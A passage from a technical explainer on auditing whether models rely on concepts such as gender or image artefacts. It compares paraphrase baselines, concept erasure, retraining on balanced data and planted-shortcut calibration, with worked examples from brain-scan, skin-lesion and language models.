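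Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The data contain 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested four edits to the descriptions, which were swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. Across the three questions, two models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

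Asking the model the same question repeatedly is not a sufficient baseline. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the random variation between repeated answers. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase.

These null results don't show that the models ignore gender. A test on one hundred descriptions has little statistical power, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, for example by making a patient sound less reliable. Such changes inflate the baseline, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. To check that the method could detect any effect, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. That rules out a complete failure of the method, but detecting an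 effect this large is little evidence that it could detect a small one.

Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of each change. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 of 100 treatment decisions, seven from yes to no and seven from no to yes. If making the patient female also changes 14, all from yes to no, the counts are equal, but only the second edit reveals a bias.

For this reason, Yang and colleagues also estimate the average shift in a chosen direction. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with paraphrasing the biography. This shift was far too consistent to be chance, so the model did use gender. But the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Gender swaps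 changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did.

An image audit needs a similar baseline. If pasting a ruler beside a mole changes the model's diagnosis, the researcher should also paste a plain strip of the same size in the same place.

### Erasing the concept from the model's activity

Changing what the model has computed is sometimes easier than changing the input. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) did this with the language model BERT, for example by removing information about a word's part of speech from the activations entering the layer that predicts words.

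In the earlier example with two units, the predicted age depended on h₁ + h₂, while h₁ − h₂ encoded sex. Setting the difference to zero and keeping the sum makes sex unreadable but leaves every predicted age unchanged.

Erasure becomes misleading when the concept correlates with the target. Suppose a brain-age model does not use sex, but the men in the pool are older on average than the women, with a correlation of 0.3 between sex and age. In the earlier brain-age example, the standard deviation of age was 7.5 years and predictions rose by 0.75 years for each year of age. With equal numbers of men and women, the average man is 4.5 years older than the average woman, and his predicted age is about 3.4 years higher.

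An eraser fitted to this pool has to remove the 3.4-year gap between men's and women's average predicted ages, because a probe could otherwise use predicted age to guess sex. The least disruptive way is to subtract 1.7 years from every man's prediction and add 1.7 to every woman's. Under the earlier assumptions, this raises the mean absolute error from 2.99 to 3.46 years. The increase is about ten times the error gap calculated for a model that really did use sex, and a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that this model relies on sex.

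Fitting the eraser on a decorrelated set solves this. In that set, men and women have the same average age, and a model that ignores sex predicts the same average age for both. An eraser that subtracts only what can be predicted from sex therefore leaves that model's predictions unchanged.

Correlated concepts cause a similar problem. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measure it in *MANCE* using celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They erase one attribute at a time from the internal activity of CLIP, an image model, and check the damage to two sets of controls, the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated controls are wearing lipstick, wearing heavy makeup, having no beard, being attractive and having stubble.

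The weakly correlated controls show whether the erasure damages the activity in general, and the strongly correlated ones show whether it also removes concepts that tend to occur with the erased one. Some damage to strongly correlated concepts is unavoidable. Lipstick and "male" have a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude, so if each attribute splits the photographs in half, anyone who can detect lipstick can guess the person's sex with 90% accuracy, which is (1 + 0.80)/2. An eraser that makes sex completely unreadable therefore has to make lipstick harder to read too.

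Avitan and colleagues set a limit on this damage, measured as the percentage-point drop in a probe's average accuracy on the five controls. The table gives the number of attributes for which their best method stayed within the limit.

| Largest acceptable loss | Weakly correlated controls | Strongly correlated controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 39 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| 3 points | 40 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

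A study that checked only unrelated attributes would therefore greatly overstate how precise erasure is. If erasing "male" changes a model's predictions, the model may have been relying on a correlated attribute, such as whether the person is wearing lipstick.

Erasure can also leave part of a concept behind. LEACE, a standard method, removes everything that a linear probe can detect. But in 39 combinations of language model and concept, a new nonlinear probe could still predict the concept after LEACE, with accuracy 18 to 19 points higher than always guessing the more common answer. Later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so if the model's predictions don't change after LEACE, it may still be using what remains of the concept.

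Erasure can also push the activity into a state that no real input would produce, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. MANCE reduces this risk by changing each case's activity only in directions in which the activity of similar, unedited cases varies. With this constraint, the method kept the loss on the controls within 1 point in 33 of the 39 combinations, compared with 20 without it.

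Avitan and colleagues measure only what probes can read. To test what the model does with that information, an audit has to put the edited activity back into the model and look at its predictions. This isn't possible with every eraser. Obliviator, the strongest competitor to MANCE, can change the number of units, so its output may no longer fit the next layer. The audit should also erase a random direction that changes the activity by the same amount. If that affects the predictions just as much, the model is sensitive to any disturbance, as DeepSeek-R1 was to any rewording.

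### Retraining on balanced data

Rane and colleagues used retraining to check a second brain-scan model, which distinguishes people who binge drink at least weekly from people who say they never do. ICON had attributed this model's output mainly to sex. Linear probe scores were also high for the outcome itself and for several health-related concepts, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real sign of binge drinking.

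The team drew two samples of about 6,000 people with matching ages. Sex and binge drinking had their natural correlation of about 0.23 in one sample and zero correlation in the other. They trained the same type of network on each sample with the same settings, then tested it on about 1,200 other people from that sample. Accuracy was 60.0% with the natural correlation and 53.3% without it, where chance is 50%.

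Sex alone could account for the higher figure. Sex and binge drinking each split the data roughly in half, so someone who knew only a person's sex would be right

(1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5%

of the time. The network did slightly worse than this simple rule. A network with a different design reached 61.2% on the same data, which is also no better than sex alone.

The 53.3% is harder to interpret. With 1,200 people, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the result is 2.3 standard errors above chance. Brain scans may contain a faint sign of binge drinking, or the network may have found another proxy. Either way, most of the original advantage over chance disappeared.

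This suggests that these scans contain little besides sex for a network to learn. It doesn't show what the first network did, because retraining produces a new network with different weights. It is easy to construct a case where what can be learned from the data differs from what a particular network learned.

In the earlier skin pictures, a ruler and the lesion each reveal the diagnosis 90% of the time. Suppose a network trained on them learns to detect only rulers. If the researcher balances the rulers and trains a new network, rulers no longer help, so the new network learns to use the lesion. Both networks are right 90% of the time on test pictures like their own training pictures, so accuracy doesn't fall even though the first network used only the ruler.

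Retraining can also wrongly suggest that the first model relied on the concept. Even if that model ignored it, accuracy can fall after retraining because balancing may weaken the correlation between the target and some other cue. Accuracy can also fall because balancing leaves fewer cases to learn from. Rane and colleagues avoided this second problem by giving both networks samples of about the same size.

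The preprint reports each network's accuracy only on people from its own sample. An ordinary test with a decorrelated set, using the balanced sample's held-out people, could have shown whether the first network relied on sex. A network that used only sex would have dropped to 50% accuracy on them.

ICON attributes about 40% of the variance in the first network's output to sex. If the network predicted binge drinking without using sex, and its errors were unrelated to sex, the correlation between its output and sex could be at most 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. Together with the retraining result, this difference makes a good case that the network relied on sex, which the retraining result alone would not.

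Retraining is still the right check for a claim about the data, such as the claim that brain scans reveal binge drinking in people of either sex. It shows what a type of model learns from a type of data, as does the Confounding Index of Ferrari and colleagues.

### Testing the tests on models with a planted shortcut

Each of these checks can fail, and so can the error gap and the conditional independence test. The best way to measure how often they fail is to run them on models whose reliance on the concept is known. A researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model learned it, and see whether each method detects it.

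In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays and in dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class during training. To confirm that a model had learned a signal, they took signal-free images that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to the signal's class. They accepted a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as clean only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class.

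The clean models matter as much as the others because they reveal false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that methods that highlight the important parts of an image sometimes pointed to the planted signal even when the model didn't use it. They also asked 200 people to judge models using different explanations, and none of the explanations helped people detect the signal when they hadn't been told what to look for. A decorrelated set has the same limitation, since a researcher can only balance a concept that someone has thought of and recorded.

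Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer models provide a graded version of this calibration. Across the nine models trained with the artificial microscope lens, the gain in balanced accuracy from the lens rose steadily from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

These gains depend on both how strongly the model responds to a lens and how many pictures have one. If balanced accuracy weights the nine classes equally, the gain in melanoma recognition is nine times the gain in balanced accuracy. Dividing the melanoma gain by the share of melanomas with a lens gives the effect per lens.

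| Melanomas with a lens | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) | Melanomas with a lens that the model recognised only because of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2 | about 18% |
| 40% | 1.3 | about 29% |
| 90% | 7.0 | about 70% |

From the first row to the last, the gain in accuracy grows 35-fold, while the effect per lens grows only about fourfold. A calibration should therefore specify which of the two a test should track. The error gap should follow the gain in accuracy more closely, because it also depends on the correlation in the test data.

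Rane and colleagues used the planted lenses to compare ICON with probes and two versions of TCAV. ICON gave the lens almost no weight in the clean model's output and up to 43% of the total weight in the other models' outputs. The team assumed that the clean model ignored the lens. They could have tested this with Adebayo and colleagues' 10% rule, by adding a lens to pictures of harmless moles and counting how many the model then called melanoma.

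The team also used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws simple pictures of a brain. They decide which concepts affect each picture and the outcome, and can change one concept at a time to measure its true influence on a network. They compared ICON with seven other methods on 90 networks trained on these pictures.

They did not calibrate the matched-resampling test on either kind of model. They ran it only on the brain-age model, whose true reliance on sex, blood pressure and the other concepts is unknown. The preprint therefore doesn't show how often the test detects a real proxy or raises a false alarm.

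The existing lens data would need one change before they could serve this purpose. The team inserted lenses only into melanoma pictures, so there are no harmless moles with a lens to put in a decorrelated set. Because the lens is artificial, a researcher can fill this gap by pasting it into other pictures. The calibration would then go as follows:

1. Paste lenses into the test pictures of every class, but more often into melanomas, to create a pool with a known correlation.
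2. Draw a decorrelated set and a matched control set from the pool.
3. Compute the error gap for the clean model and for each of the nine models trained with lenses.
4. Repeat this with many draws and different set sizes. The gap should centre on zero for the clean model and rise with the measured reliance of the others. The share of draws with a significant gap gives the test's false alarm rate and its power.

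A similar experiment with brain scans would show how much weight to give the brain-age model's null results. A researcher could add a small mark to some of the scans so that it has a correlation of 0.3 with age, retrain the model, and run the test with the original set sizes. The mark would be easy to detect, so the model could make nearly optimal use of it. By the earlier formula, even that would produce a gap of only about 0.07 years. The original test would probably miss a gap that small, though editing the mark out of the same scans could directly reveal that the model relies on it.
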